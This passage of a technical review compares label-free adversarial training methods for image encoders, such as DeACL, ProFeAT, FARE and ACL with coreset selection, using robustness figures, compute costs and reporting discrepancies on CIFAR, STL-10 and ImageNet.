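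The contributions of the individual changes are fairly easy to tell apart on CIFAR-100 with the larger network:

| Added to DeACL | Clean | GAMA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.90% | 24.66% |
| Projector and its losses | 57.66% | 25.04% |
| Augmentation | 52.83% | 27.13% |
| Augmentation and attack | 55.35% | 27.86% |
| Projector and augmentation | 62.01% | 26.89% |
| All three (ProFeAT) | 61.05% | 27.41% |

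The projector mainly improves clean accuracy, and augmentation mainly improves robustness. The most robust version has no projector at all.

### Gains by network size

Addepalli and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-100 with four networks. Each pair of figures gives DeACL's accuracy, then ProFeAT's.

| Network | Parameters | AutoAttack | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 21.91% → 22.61% | 51.53% → 53.47% |
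| ResNet-50 | 24 million | 23.00% → 25.86% | 53.30% → 59.34% |
| Wide-ResNet-34-10 | 46 million | 23.82% → 26.81% | 52.92% → 61.08% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 17.49% → 21.52% | 61.34% → 65.08% |

Among the three ResNets, ProFeAT's lead grows with model size on both measures, as the copying explanation predicts. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Its results don't isolate the effect of size, because its teacher was trained on ImageNet, while the other teachers were trained on CIFAR-100.

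The same pattern is stronger on CIFAR-10. With a ResNet-18 and the same teacher, ProFeAT has lower accuracy under AutoAttack than DeACL (47.02% against 48.15%), though its clean accuracy is 1.6 points higher. With the Wide-ResNet, ProFeAT is more robust than DeACL (51.95% against 48.85%) and slightly exceeds supervised TRADES (51.59%). The AutoAttack figures for DeACL and ProFeAT are averages of three runs with standard deviations below 0.2 points, so DeACL's advantage on the ResNet-18 is probably real.

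On the larger network, ProFeAT is more robust than DeACL under AutoAttack, although DeACL scores higher under ordinary PGD (57.09% versus 54.50%). Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers DeACL's score by more than eight points and ProFeAT's by less than three, so some of DeACL's apparent robustness comes from gradients that make PGD, the weaker attack, less effective.

ProFeAT's features also transfer better than DeACL's. After pretraining the larger network on CIFAR-10, a linear classifier for STL-10 reached 69.88% accuracy on clean images and 31.65% under AutoAttack with ProFeAT, compared with 66.45% and 28.43% with DeACL. When the pretraining dataset was CIFAR-100, accuracy on STL-10 under AutoAttack was 19.46% for ProFeAT and 13.49% for DeACL.

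### Whether stage two should have a projector

Zhang and colleagues found that a projector lowered DeACL's accuracy on every measure. ProFeAT depends on a projector, but this conflicts less with their finding than it seems to.

DeACL and ProFeAT agree fairly well on robustness. In ProFeAT's experiments, too, a projector usually reduces robustness somewhat once strong augmentation is in use. Robust accuracy is 27.41% in the published version and 27.86% without a projector. The drop in DeACL was larger, 2.83 points under AutoAttack. DeACL's version may have had no loss term on the features themselves, in which case nothing would have trained them directly to be stable. When ProFeAT applied both loss terms only to the projected outputs, robust accuracy fell to 26.90% and clean accuracy to 59.65%.

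The results conflict mainly on clean accuracy, which fell by 1.37 points in DeACL's test and rose by 4.76 in ProFeAT's. DeACL's test used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the combination in which ProFeAT gains least. ProFeAT's used a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-100, where the larger student can copy more of the teacher and the classifier has to separate 100 classes. The type of projector also matters, and one poor choice in ProFeAT's experiments lowered clean accuracy by almost 15 points. Leaving out the projector is reasonable for a small network on an easy dataset, but ProFeAT's version is clearly better for a larger network.

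### Large pretrained encoders as teachers

Because stage two accepts any teacher, researchers can skip stage one and download a large pretrained encoder instead. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, tried this with DeACL and a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet using DINO, a self-distillation method that needs no labels. They ran the adversarial stage on ImageNet too, then fitted linear classifiers for other datasets.

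The outcome depended on the attack. An attack that moves the features as far as possible in any direction left 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 1% for the original encoder, while PGD on the classifier left 2%. The two attacks left 55% and 3% on CIFAR-100, and 83% and 23% on STL-10. In segmentation and depth estimation, there was also some resistance to the feature attack and almost none to attacks on the task itself. Like the untargeted attacks in BYORL, the feature attack can move an image's features a long way without bringing them near a class boundary.

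Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute the failure to the change of dataset, and note that STL-10, the exception, consists of ImageNet pictures. That may be part of the reason, but their settings also put DeACL at a disadvantage. They trained with perturbations of up to 4/255 and tested with 8/255. They used no weight decay, although too little of it had lowered DeACL's score by ten points in the original experiments. They also say they computed the training attack on the original encoder, whereas DeACL attacks the student as it learns. If their code does the same, the student never trained on attacks computed against itself. In ProFeAT's CIFAR-100 tests, DeACL reached 17.49% under AutoAttack with the same architecture, which suggests that the method can work with vision transformers.

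FARE, which Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced, has a different purpose. CLIP is an encoder trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, and many systems that combine images with language rely on its exact outputs. FARE makes a robust copy that can replace the original without retraining those systems. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FARE}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \big\|f_2(x+\delta)-f_1(x)\big\|_2^2$$

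where $f_1$ is the original CLIP encoder. This is the direct matching that Zhang and colleagues rejected for DeACL, with squared distance instead of cosine similarity, because some systems also use the length of CLIP's vectors. The choice makes sense for a replacement part. In ProFeAT's experiments, matching attacked outputs to the teacher's everywhere raised clean accuracy from 61.05% to 65.34% and lowered robust accuracy from 27.41% to 22.40%, so direct matching keeps the student closer to its teacher at the expense of robustness.

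Schlarmann and colleagues trained for only two epochs on ImageNet without labels and put the resulting encoder into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Averaged over four captioning and question-answering tasks, LLaVA's score under attacks of 4/255 rose from 1.0 to 26.3, while its clean score fell from 76.2 to 65.0. With an encoder finetuned using ImageNet labels, LLaVA scored lower, with 24.0 under attack and 55.2 clean. Training towards fixed classes distorts features that other tasks need, and pseudo-targets avoid this.

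Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, found that FARE becomes unstable at larger budgets, with clean accuracy dropping sharply early in training. Their remedy limits how far the clean features may move:

$$\big\|f_2(x)-f_1(x)\big\|_2^2\le\rho\,\big\|f_1(x)\big\|_2^2$$

For each image, a small extra network sets the penalty for breaking this limit. LORE in effect restores the clean matching term that DeACL included and FARE dropped. LORE's adjustable weight on that term balanced clean and robust accuracy better than a fixed weight did.

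They also applied LORE and FARE to DINOv2, a successor to DINO, and tested on ImageNet with the improved PGD from AutoAttack. LORE improved clean accuracy more consistently than robustness. With a ViT-B/14 trained at 8/255, LORE had 80.5% clean accuracy, compared with FARE's 69.4%, and 21.8% accuracy under attacks of 8/255, compared with 16.0%. With the smaller ViT-S/14 trained at 4/255, LORE had higher clean accuracy than FARE (77.3% vs. 69.2%) but slightly lower accuracy under attacks of 4/255 (30.3% vs. 30.7%).

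Robust copies can improve on the original in some uses. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that image similarity scores from robust CLIP encoders match human judgments more closely, with 3 to 7% higher accuracy on unattacked images. The paper also applies FARE to DINO and DINOv2.

Two papers from 2026 extend label-free finetuning to new components and other kinds of image distortion. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* applies it to tokenizers, which turn an image into a sequence of symbols for a larger model. Supervised adversarial training gave the best results on Imagenette, the dataset it trained on, but badly hurt clean performance when the tokenizer went back into a larger model for other tasks. Label-free training improved robustness on other datasets as well. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust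 Representation Learning* trains a student on distorted images to match the features that a frozen vision transformer computes from the clean originals, both for each patch and for the whole image. Matching patch features might suit tasks such as segmentation, where DeACL failed, but the distortions in the paper are not adversarial attacks.

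## Training cost and pretraining on ImageNet

DeACL and ProFeAT run no attacks during their long contrastive stage, so they take much less compute to train than most single-stage methods. Most of this research has used CIFAR-sized images because attacking every image for 1,000 epochs takes so much compute, and only a few groups have pretrained robust encoders on ImageNet without labels.

### Counting passes through the network

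Most of the computation in training is forward and backward passes through the network. A forward pass computes the output for one view, and a backward pass computes a gradient from that output. A PGD step takes one of each for every view it attacks, and the weight update that follows takes one of each for every view in the loss. The number of these forward-and-backward passes per image is a rough measure of computation that doesn't depend on the hardware.

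SimCLR trains on two views without an attack, so it needs 2 passes. ACL needs 14. It runs five attack steps on each of two views, which takes 10 passes, and then trains on two clean and two attacked views, which takes 4. BYORL runs 40 attack steps on each of its two views and trains on both results, for a total of 82 passes through its online network. Its target network adds two forward passes, which take less compute because they need no gradient.

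| Method | Attack passes | Training passes | Passes per image and epoch | Epochs | Total per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| RoCL | 7 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| ACL, DynACL | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1,000 | 14,000 |
| BYORL | 80 | 2 | 82 | 1,000 | 82,000 |
| DeACL, stage one | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| DeACL, stage two | 5 | 2 | 7 | about 100 | about 700 |

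Zhang and colleagues' appendix gives 1,000 epochs for stage one of DeACL but no number for stage two. Their training curves run past epoch 80, so the table uses an assumed value of 100. Even with 200 epochs in stage two, DeACL would need 3,400 passes, about a quarter of ACL's 14,000.

Some measured training times are close to what the pass counts predict. *Cluster-Guided Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Contrastive Learning*, which introduces the two-stage method CGACL, lists training times on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. On CIFAR-10, plain SimCLR took 7.36 hours and DynACL took 52.49, which is 7.1 times as long; the predicted factor is 7.

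Pass counts are a less reliable guide to training time for methods that attack only one view. RoCL needs fewer passes than ACL, but Zhang and colleagues measured a longer training time for it. AMOC needs about 7 passes per image, half as many as ACL, yet an epoch of either method took about the same time in the AMOC experiments, possibly because the code runs the clean view through the network again at every attack step, although the output for that view doesn't change.

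BYORL could probably be trained with much less compute. With the adaptive step size that Gowal and colleagues normally used, 20 attack steps gave 43.27% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 40 steps gave 43.64%, and 60 steps did not improve it further. Stopping at 20 steps would cut the passes from 82 to 42 and lower accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Even with 10 steps, or 22 passes, accuracy was 40.59%. As published, BYORL took about 19 hours on 32 Google TPU v3 cores with the double-width ResNet-34, and three days with the quadruple-width one.

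### Multiplying or adding two slowdowns

It may seem odd that two training stages can take less time than one. Zhang and colleagues explain it by starting from ordinary supervised training and considering two slowdowns. Learning without labels takes $M$ times as many epochs, and attacking the images makes each epoch $N$ times as long. A single-stage method attacks images in every one of its extra epochs, so the slowdowns multiply. With two stages, the first has only the extra epochs and the second has only the attacks, so the costs add:

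$$\text{one stage: } M\times N\qquad\qquad \text{two stages: } M+N$$

With the example values $M=10$ and $N=7$, joint training takes 70 times as much computation as ordinary supervised training, and separate training takes 17 times as much.

The pass counts fit this argument closely. Suppose ordinary supervised training takes 100 epochs with one pass per image. SimCLR trains for ten times as many epochs with two views per image, which gives 2,000 passes, so $M$ is 20. ACL makes seven times as many passes per epoch as SimCLR, so $N$ is 7. The formulas give 140 for one stage and 27 for two. Multiplied by the 100 supervised passes, these match ACL's 14,000 passes and DeACL's 2,700.

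The saving from separating the stages, $MN/(M+N)$, is always below the smaller of the two factors, so it can't exceed 7-fold when attacks slow training by a factor of 7. It would be larger for a method with a stronger attack, such as BYORL, whose 40 steps make each epoch take 41 times as much computation. With $M=20$, the saving would then be about 13-fold.

The argument also assumes that the adversarial stage needs no more epochs than supervised adversarial training. This seems reasonable, since Addepalli and colleagues say that DeACL's second stage requires a similar amount of compute to supervised adversarial training.

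### Measured training times

Zhang and colleagues report training time in GPU-days, the number of days multiplied by the number of graphics cards. RoCL took 3.18 GPU-days, ACL 2.65, AdvCL 12.60 and DeACL 0.45. AdvCL is slow partly because it adds another view and a loss on pseudo-labels, which come from an encoder pretrained on ImageNet. Its 12.60 GPU-days don't include the time to pretrain that encoder.

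DeACL's 0.45 days (10.8 hours) almost certainly cover both stages. Zhang and colleagues plot it as total training time, and the timings in the CGACL paper are consistent with this. In those timings, DeACL took 9.34 hours on CIFAR-10, including 7.36 hours for the SimCLR stage it shares with CGACL, which leaves about 2 hours for stage two. The same subtraction on CIFAR-100 also leaves 2 hours, close to the 2.21 hours that 100 epochs of CGACL's own adversarial stage took. If the 10.8 hours covered stage two alone, that stage would have taken about five times as long as it did in the CGACL timings.

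Two other groups timed some of the same methods. Luo and colleagues used one RTX 3090. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who also proposed AIR, used one RTX A5000 in *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection*. The table gives all times in GPU-hours.

| Method | DeACL paper | RTX 3090 | RTX A5000 | RTX 2080 Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 76.3 | – | – | – |
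| ACL | 63.6 | 32.7 | 42.8 | – |
| AdvCL | 302.4 | 105.0 | 57.8 | 85.8 |
| DynACL | – | 29.4 | 42.9 | 52.5 |
| DynACL++ | – | 30.3 | – | 53.7 |
| DeACL | 10.8 | – | – | 9.3 |

These columns can't be merged by rescaling for hardware speed, because no single factor works. AdvCL took 4.8 times as long as ACL in the first column, 3.2 times in the second and 1.4 times in the third. It also ran faster on the RTX 2080 Ti than on the newer RTX 3090, although DynACL took 1.8 times as long on the older card. The groups must have used different code or settings. Zhang and colleagues also trained AdvCL on four cards and RoCL on two, and splitting a job across cards usually wastes some time. Only comparisons within a column mean much. AdvCL is the slowest method in every column, and DeACL is the fastest in each column that includes it.

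DynACL was slightly faster than ACL in Luo and colleagues' test. They attribute this to the stop-gradient, which skips part of the backward pass. Xu and colleagues left out the stop-gradient, and their times for the two methods are nearly equal. DynACL++'s post-processing adds about an hour.

Supervised adversarial training took 5.2 hours on the RTX A5000, an eighth of ACL's time. Labels therefore save a lot of computation and improve accuracy, so label-free pretraining makes economic sense mainly when labels are expensive or many tasks will share one encoder.

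### Training on a chosen subset

Separating the stages reduces the number of epochs that need attacks. Xu and colleagues instead reduce the number of images in each epoch, using robustness-aware coreset selection (RCS). A coreset is a small part of a dataset chosen to represent the whole. Unlike earlier selection methods for adversarial training, RCS doesn't need labels.

The selection criterion is how far an attack can move the network's output. Write $h_\theta$ for the encoder and projector together, and $d$ for a distance between outputs, in practice the KL divergence. The representational divergence of an image is

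$$\ell_{\mathrm{RD}}(x;\theta)=\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} d\big(h_\theta(x'),\,h_\theta(x)\big)$$

A robust encoder has a low divergence. The ideal coreset $S$ is the one that gives the lowest total divergence on a separate set of unlabelled images $U$ after ACL has trained on $S$. Nobody could train a network on every possible subset to find it, so Xu and colleagues consider only the effect of a single gradient step. They also select whole batches instead of single images. To first order, adding a batch $B$ reduces the divergence by

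$$\mathrm{gain}(B)\approx \eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RD}}(U;\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACL}}(B;\theta)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The gain is large when the step that lowers ACL's loss on the batch also lowers the divergence on $U$. On CIFAR-10, the procedure is:

1. Train on all the images for 100 of the 1,000 epochs, so that the gradients become informative.
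2. Split the training set into batches of 512 and compute the gradient of ACL's loss for each one.
3. Compute the gradient of the divergence on $U$, and add the batch with the highest gain to the coreset.
4. Update a temporary copy of the weights with that batch's gradient. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the coreset is large enough.
5. Train the real network on the coreset for 20 epochs, then return to step 2 and select a new one.

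Two shortcuts keep the selection cheap. It uses gradients for the projector only, and its attacks have three steps instead of five.

Xu and colleagues prove that this greedy search comes within a certain distance of the best subset, but the guarantee is very loose. For the proof, they add a constant $\sigma>1$ to the objective for every selected image. All candidate subsets have the same size, so this doesn't change their ranking. But the permitted error grows with $\sigma$ times the number of selected images, and can easily exceed the divergence. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

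These are results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a linear classifier trained on clean images (SLF):

| Pretraining | Images used after warm-up | Hours | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | All | 42.8 | 78.87% | 39.19% |
| ACL | Random 20% | 11.8 | 72.01% | 29.87% |
| ACL | Selected 20% | 13.0 | 75.96% | 37.21% |
| ACL | Selected 10% | 9.3 | 74.67% | 34.30% |
| ACL | Selected 5% | 7.6 | 72.56% | 32.49% |
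| DynACL | All | 42.9 | 75.39% | 45.05% |
| DynACL | Selected 20% | 13.1 | 75.16% | 44.32% |

Training on 20% of the images is 3.3 times as fast and lowers robustness by two points with ACL and by less than one with DynACL. Almost all of the speed-up comes from using fewer images. The warm-up and the 900 epochs on a fifth of the data equal 280 full epochs, which should take about 12 hours, and selecting the images adds little more than an hour. The selection is worth the extra time, because ACL is over seven points more robust with selected images than with random ones.

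Xu and colleagues call the loss of robustness slight, which is fair for the 20% coresets on CIFAR-10 but not for smaller ones. ACL lost almost five points with 10% of the images. On STL-10, DynACL fell from 46.51% to 43.27% even with a 20% coreset, while its training time fell from 74.7 to 22.9 hours. A longer warm-up recovers most of the loss. With 300 warm-up epochs and a 20% coreset, ACL reached 39.01% on CIFAR-10 in 19.6 hours.

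Selecting a coreset probably preserves more accuracy than training on all the images for fewer epochs. The second method is simpler, and about 300 epochs would take as long as training with the 20% coreset. But in the AMOC experiments, ACL lost 7.5 points of PGD accuracy when its training was cut from 1,000 epochs to 200. The comparison is rough because the coreset and AMOC experiments used different attacks and numbers of epochs.

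Weaker attacks also save time, but they produce almost no robustness. With a single attack step, ACL took 21.7 hours to train and reached 86.70% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under AutoAttack. DynACL reached 1.02% under AutoAttack. The same kind of single-step attack works in supervised training, where a ResNet-18 reached 41.04% under AutoAttack after 25 minutes on the same type of card. Gowal and colleagues concluded from BYORL that label-free training needs stronger attacks than supervised training does, and these results suggest that this holds for methods with negatives too.

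RCS makes single-stage methods almost as fast to train as DeACL. It would speed up DeACL less, because the adversarial stage takes only about two of DeACL's nine hours of training.

### Three different ImageNet experiments

Xu and colleagues, Gowal and colleagues, and the CGACL team all pretrained models without labels on ImageNet or part of it, but their settings were very different.

| Methods | Classes | Image size | Main network | Budget | Test data | Test attack |
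|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYORL | 1,000 | Probably 224 × 224 | ResNet-50, four times as wide | 4/255 | ImageNet | Two parts of AutoAttack |
| ACL with RCS | 1,000 | 32 × 32 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack |
| DeACL, DynACL, CGACL | 100 | 224 × 224 | ResNet-18 | Apparently 8/255 | ImageNet-100 | PGD, AutoAttack |

Accuracies from different rows of this table aren't comparable. A budget of 4/255 allows half the change per pixel that 8/255 does, 100 classes are easier to tell apart than 1,000, and CIFAR results after ImageNet pretraining measure how well the training transfers to another dataset. The most useful comparisons are between methods in the last row, because one team tested them all in the same way.

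The Imagenette results for DynACL with AIR don't fit in any row either, since Imagenette has only ten classes. FARE, LORE and the DeACL experiments of Kowalczuk and colleagues also used ImageNet images, but they started from large encoders already pretrained in the ordinary way.

### BYORL on full ImageNet

Gowal and colleagues trained BYORL on ImageNet for 300 epochs using 128 TPU cores. They kept the 40-step attack, so training took roughly 32 billion passes through the network. That is about 45 times as many as ACL needs on CIFAR-10, and the network was much larger. They then trained linear classifiers with different numbers of labels. Each pair of figures gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 4/255.

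| Share of labels | Classifier trained on attacked images | Classifier trained on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65.14%, 45.44% | 65.27%, 43.83% |
| 10% | 62.39%, 41.58% | 62.40%, 41.06% |
| 1% | 47.07%, 31.57% | 47.64%, 31.99% |

As on CIFAR-10, almost all the robustness comes from pretraining. Attacking the images in the labelled stage adds at most 1.6 points. The results with few labels are the most impressive. Gowal and colleagues cite an accuracy of 25.4% for ordinary supervised training with 1% of the labels and no attack, and BYORL exceeds that even under attack.

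With all the labels, BYORL reaches 45.44%, compared with 39.7% for standard adversarial training and 47.00% for the best supervised method at the time. The 39.7% was measured under a weaker attack, which if anything favours the supervised network. But the comparison doesn't show that BYORL is the better training method, because it doesn't control for network size and BYORL's network was very large.

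BYORL also kept 65.48% accuracy against $\ell_2$ perturbations of length up to 128/255, four points below its clean accuracy. This limit makes the attack even weaker on large images than on CIFAR-10.

### ACL on shrunken ImageNet

Xu and colleagues call their run the first efficient use of ACL on the full ImageNet dataset. They shrank the images to CIFAR size and used a 5% coreset. Training on all the images would have taken an estimated 650.2 hours, or 27 days, on four RTX A5000 cards, so they didn't attempt it. Pretraining with RCS took 111.8 hours.

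Their appendix gives a 200-epoch warm-up in a 200-epoch run, which would leave no epochs for the coreset. This must be a misprint. The version with random selection took 94.3 hours, or 14.5% of the estimated full time, which is exactly what a 20-epoch warm-up would give.

The encoders' AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR was as follows, with a frozen encoder (SLF) and after adversarial full finetuning (AFF):

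| ImageNet pretraining | Hours | CIFAR-10, SLF | CIFAR-10, AFF | CIFAR-100, SLF | CIFAR-100, AFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, no attack | 147.4 | 0.01% | 49.71% | 0.01% | 25.11% |
| ACL, random 5% | 94.3 | 15.89% | 50.12% | 10.50% | 25.46% |
| ACL, selected 5% | 111.8 | 22.45% | 52.21% | 14.55% | 28.24% |

Some robustness transfers from ImageNet to CIFAR with the encoder frozen, but on CIFAR-10 it is far below the 39.19% that ACL reached with a smaller network pretrained on CIFAR-10 itself. After AFF, robust pretraining with RCS beats clean pretraining by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 on CIFAR-100, while robust pretraining with random selection has almost no advantage over clean pretraining. Without a run on the full dataset, we can't tell how much robustness was lost by using the small coreset.

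### ImageNet-100 at full resolution

The CGACL experiments on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, are the best direct comparison of several methods on large images. In its second stage, CGACL groups the features into clusters once per epoch, and its attack pushes each image away from its own cluster and towards a distant one. These are SLF results with a ResNet-18:

| Method | Hours | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
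|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeACL | 204.9 | 48.28% | 27.16% | 17.40% |
| DynACL | 240.7 | 55.06% | 16.26% | 11.18% |
| DynACL++ | 254.1 | 56.24% | 22.66% | 19.42% |
| DynACL++ with AIR | 328.0 | 47.08% | 21.64% | 18.92% |
| CGACL | 215.7 | 56.66% | 31.91% | 23.90% |

CGACL had the highest accuracy on all three measures and took only 5% longer than DeACL. It also beat DeACL under AutoAttack with five other networks, by between 5 and 9 points. The largest gap was with a small vision transformer, where CGACL reached 19.52% and DeACL 10.44%. The team that ran the comparison also designed CGACL, and may have tuned it more carefully than the other methods.

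Among the older methods, DeACL is 4.5 points ahead of DynACL++ under PGD but two points behind under AutoAttack. Post-processing added 8.2 points to DynACL's AutoAttack accuracy on ImageNet-100, compared with 1.4 on CIFAR-10.

The two-stage methods lose most of their speed advantage on ImageNet-100, where DynACL took only 1.2 times as long as DeACL, compared with 5.6 times as long on CIFAR-10. This may be partly because DynACL ran for fewer epochs. At the speed of CGACL's adversarial stage, 14,000 passes would have taken about 326 hours, but DynACL finished in 241.

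The contrastive stage is also surprisingly slow. It took 190.9 of CGACL's 215.7 hours, while 100 epochs of adversarial training took 16.3 and clustering took 8.4. Each contrastive pass took about four times as long as an adversarial one, perhaps because loading and randomly altering large photographs took longer than running the network. Faster attacks would therefore save CGACL or DeACL very little time on ImageNet-100. Replacing the contrastive stage with a downloaded encoder, as FARE does, would save almost 90% of the total time.

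## Reported robust accuracy compared across methods

DeACL takes far less time to train than ACL, and DynACL takes no more, but the time saved is only useful if the resulting encoders are at least as robust as ACL's. This is hard to check because most published accuracies come from the group that designed the method, and two groups' results for the same method can differ by as much as the results for two competing methods.

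### Frozen encoders on three datasets

The table below gives results for a ResNet-18 with a frozen encoder and a linear classifier trained on clean images (SLF). "AA" is accuracy under AutoAttack. AdvCL (Fan and colleagues) attacks the unaltered image instead of a crop, adds a view that keeps only fine detail, and trains on pseudo-labels from an encoder pretrained on ImageNet. Luo and colleagues also tested a version of AdvCL that makes its pseudo-labels without ImageNet.

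| Pretraining | CIFAR-10, AA | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-100, AA | CIFAR-100, clean | STL-10, AA | STL-10, clean | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 46.23% | 84.35% | 23.27% | 58.98% | 29.21% | 49.38% | Luo and colleagues |
| RoCL | 26.12% | 77.90% | 8.72% | 42.93% | 26.51% | 78.19% | Luo and colleagues |
| ACL | 37.62% | 79.32% | 15.68% | 45.34% | 33.24% | 71.21% | Luo and colleagues |
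| AdvCL without ImageNet | 37.46% | 73.23% | 15.45% | 37.58% | 45.26% | 72.11% | Luo and colleagues |
| AdvCL | 42.57% | 80.85% | 19.78% | 48.34% | – | – | Fan and colleagues |
| DynACL | 45.04% | 77.41% | 19.25% | 45.73% | 46.59% | 69.67% | Luo and colleagues |
| DynACL++ | 46.46% | 79.81% | 20.05% | 52.26% | 47.21% | 70.93% | Luo and colleagues |
| DynACL++ with AIR | 46.99% | 81.80% | 20.61% | 53.93% | 47.90% | 71.44% | Xu and colleagues |
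| DeACL | 45.31% | 80.17% | 20.34% | 52.79% | – | – | Zhang and colleagues |
| DeACL, different teacher | 48.15% | 80.05% | 21.91% | 51.53% | – | – | Addepalli and colleagues |
| ProFeAT | 47.02% | 81.68% | 22.61% | 53.47% | – | – | Addepalli and colleagues |
| 3SAT | 49.73% | 89.14% | 28.04% | 57.89% | – | – | Fang and colleagues |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 20 percentage points since RoCL. DeACL, DynACL++ and ProFeAT all score between 45% and 48%, too close to rank. 3SAT scores higher, and its lead is clear on CIFAR-100. However, its figures come only from its designers, and their result after full finetuning was hard to believe.

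On CIFAR-100, only 3SAT scores higher than supervised adversarial training. On STL-10, the pretraining methods score higher, because supervised training has only 5,000 labelled images, while pretraining can also use the 100,000 unlabelled ones. DynACL++ exceeds the supervised network there by 18 points in robust accuracy and 22 points in clean accuracy. Of the three datasets, STL-10 most resembles the setting these methods are meant for.

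### One method, several scores

The next table lists CIFAR-10 results for methods that more than one group has reported, again with a frozen ResNet-18.

| Pretraining | Reported by | AutoAttack | PGD | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | Fan and colleagues | 28.38% | 39.54% | 79.90% |
| RoCL | Zhang and colleagues | 23.38% | 39.54% | 79.90% |
| RoCL | Luo and colleagues | 26.12% | – | 77.90% |
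| ACL | Fan and colleagues | 39.13% | 42.87% | 77.88% |
| ACL | Luo and colleagues | 37.62% | 40.44% | 79.32% |
| ACL | Xu and colleagues | 37.39% | – | 78.27% |
| Supervised | Fan and colleagues | 42.22% | 44.40% | 79.77% |
| Supervised | Luo and colleagues | 46.23% | – | 84.35% |
| Supervised, TRADES | Addepalli and colleagues | 47.60% | 49.35% | 83.74% |

RoCL's 23.38% is almost certainly a typing error. The DeACL paper's SLF table has 24 accuracies for earlier methods, and all match the AdvCL paper to the last digit except this one, where an 8 has become a 3. Similarly, 29 of the 30 figures in the full finetuning table match, but RoCL's 22.38% on CIFAR-100 has become 22.28%. A new test would have changed more than one digit. The ProFeAT paper also lists 23.38%, but Addepalli and colleagues say they took their ResNet-18 baselines from the DeACL paper, so this isn't a second measurement.

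Luo and colleagues' 26.12% for RoCL looks like a real rerun, since the clean accuracy differs too. The three results for ACL also look like real reruns. Xu and colleagues downloaded ACL's published weights, trained the classifier with Luo and colleagues' code, and got an AutoAttack score within a quarter of a point of theirs. Fan and colleagues' robust accuracy was 1.5 points higher and their clean accuracy 1.4 points lower. They started the classifier's training at ten times the learning rate and reported the best checkpoint, while Luo and colleagues reported the last one. These choices could easily explain the differences.

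The error bars in these papers don't include variation between research groups. Xu and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.06 points for ACL's AutoAttack score over three finetuning runs, but different groups report scores that are 1.74 points apart. A lead of less than about two points means little if the two numbers come from different papers.

The choice of classifier also affects reported accuracy. Addepalli and colleagues kept the same wide ProFeAT encoder but replaced its linear classifier with a two-layer network, also trained on clean images. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 87.44% to 89.37%, while accuracy under GAMA, the faster substitute for AutoAttack, fell from 52.24% to 50.00%.

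### The gap between PGD and AutoAttack

Some encoders lose much more accuracy than others when the attack changes from PGD to AutoAttack. The table gives this drop on CIFAR-10, first with a frozen encoder and then, where the same paper reports it, after adversarial full finetuning (AFF).

| Pretraining | PGD, SLF | AutoAttack, SLF | Gap, SLF | Gap, AFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 39.54% | 28.38% | 11.2 points | 3.5 points |
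| DeACL | 53.95% | 45.31% | 8.6 points | 3.8 points |
| AdvCL | 50.45% | 42.57% | 7.9 points | 3.0 points |
| DeACL, different teacher | 52.97% | 48.15% | 4.8 points | – |
| ACL | 42.87% | 39.13% | 3.7 points | 3.6 points |
| DynACL | 48.40% | 45.04% | 3.4 points | – |
| DynACL++ | 49.21% | 46.46% | 2.8 points | – |
| ProFeAT | 49.55% | 47.02% | 2.5 points | – |
| Supervised | 44.40% | 42.22% | 2.2 points | 3.7 points |

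These gaps are large enough to change the ranking. Under PGD, AdvCL is two points ahead of DynACL, but under AutoAttack it is 2.5 points behind. DeACL leads DynACL++ by almost five points under PGD and trails it by one under AutoAttack. (With the mistyped 23.38%, RoCL's gap would have been 16 points, which would have made it look even more fragile than it is.)

A large gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy shows that PGD overstates an encoder's robustness, because AutoAttack can break many images that PGD can't. The gap alone doesn't show why PGD failed on them, since AutoAttack differs from PGD in several ways and any of them could explain the extra errors. Addepalli and colleagues treat the gap as a sign of gradient masking. Separate scores for AutoAttack's four attacks would help narrow this down. If the gradient-free Square Attack broke more images than the gradient-based attacks, masking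 would be the likely cause.

Fan and colleagues also tested for gradient masking by giving PGD more steps and a larger budget. AdvCL stayed ahead of the other methods at every setting, which they took as evidence that its robustness was real. AdvCL also keeps its lead over RoCL and ACL under AutoAttack, but AutoAttack lowers its measured robust accuracy by eight points. The stronger PGD tests would not necessarily have revealed that drop, so other attacks are needed as well.

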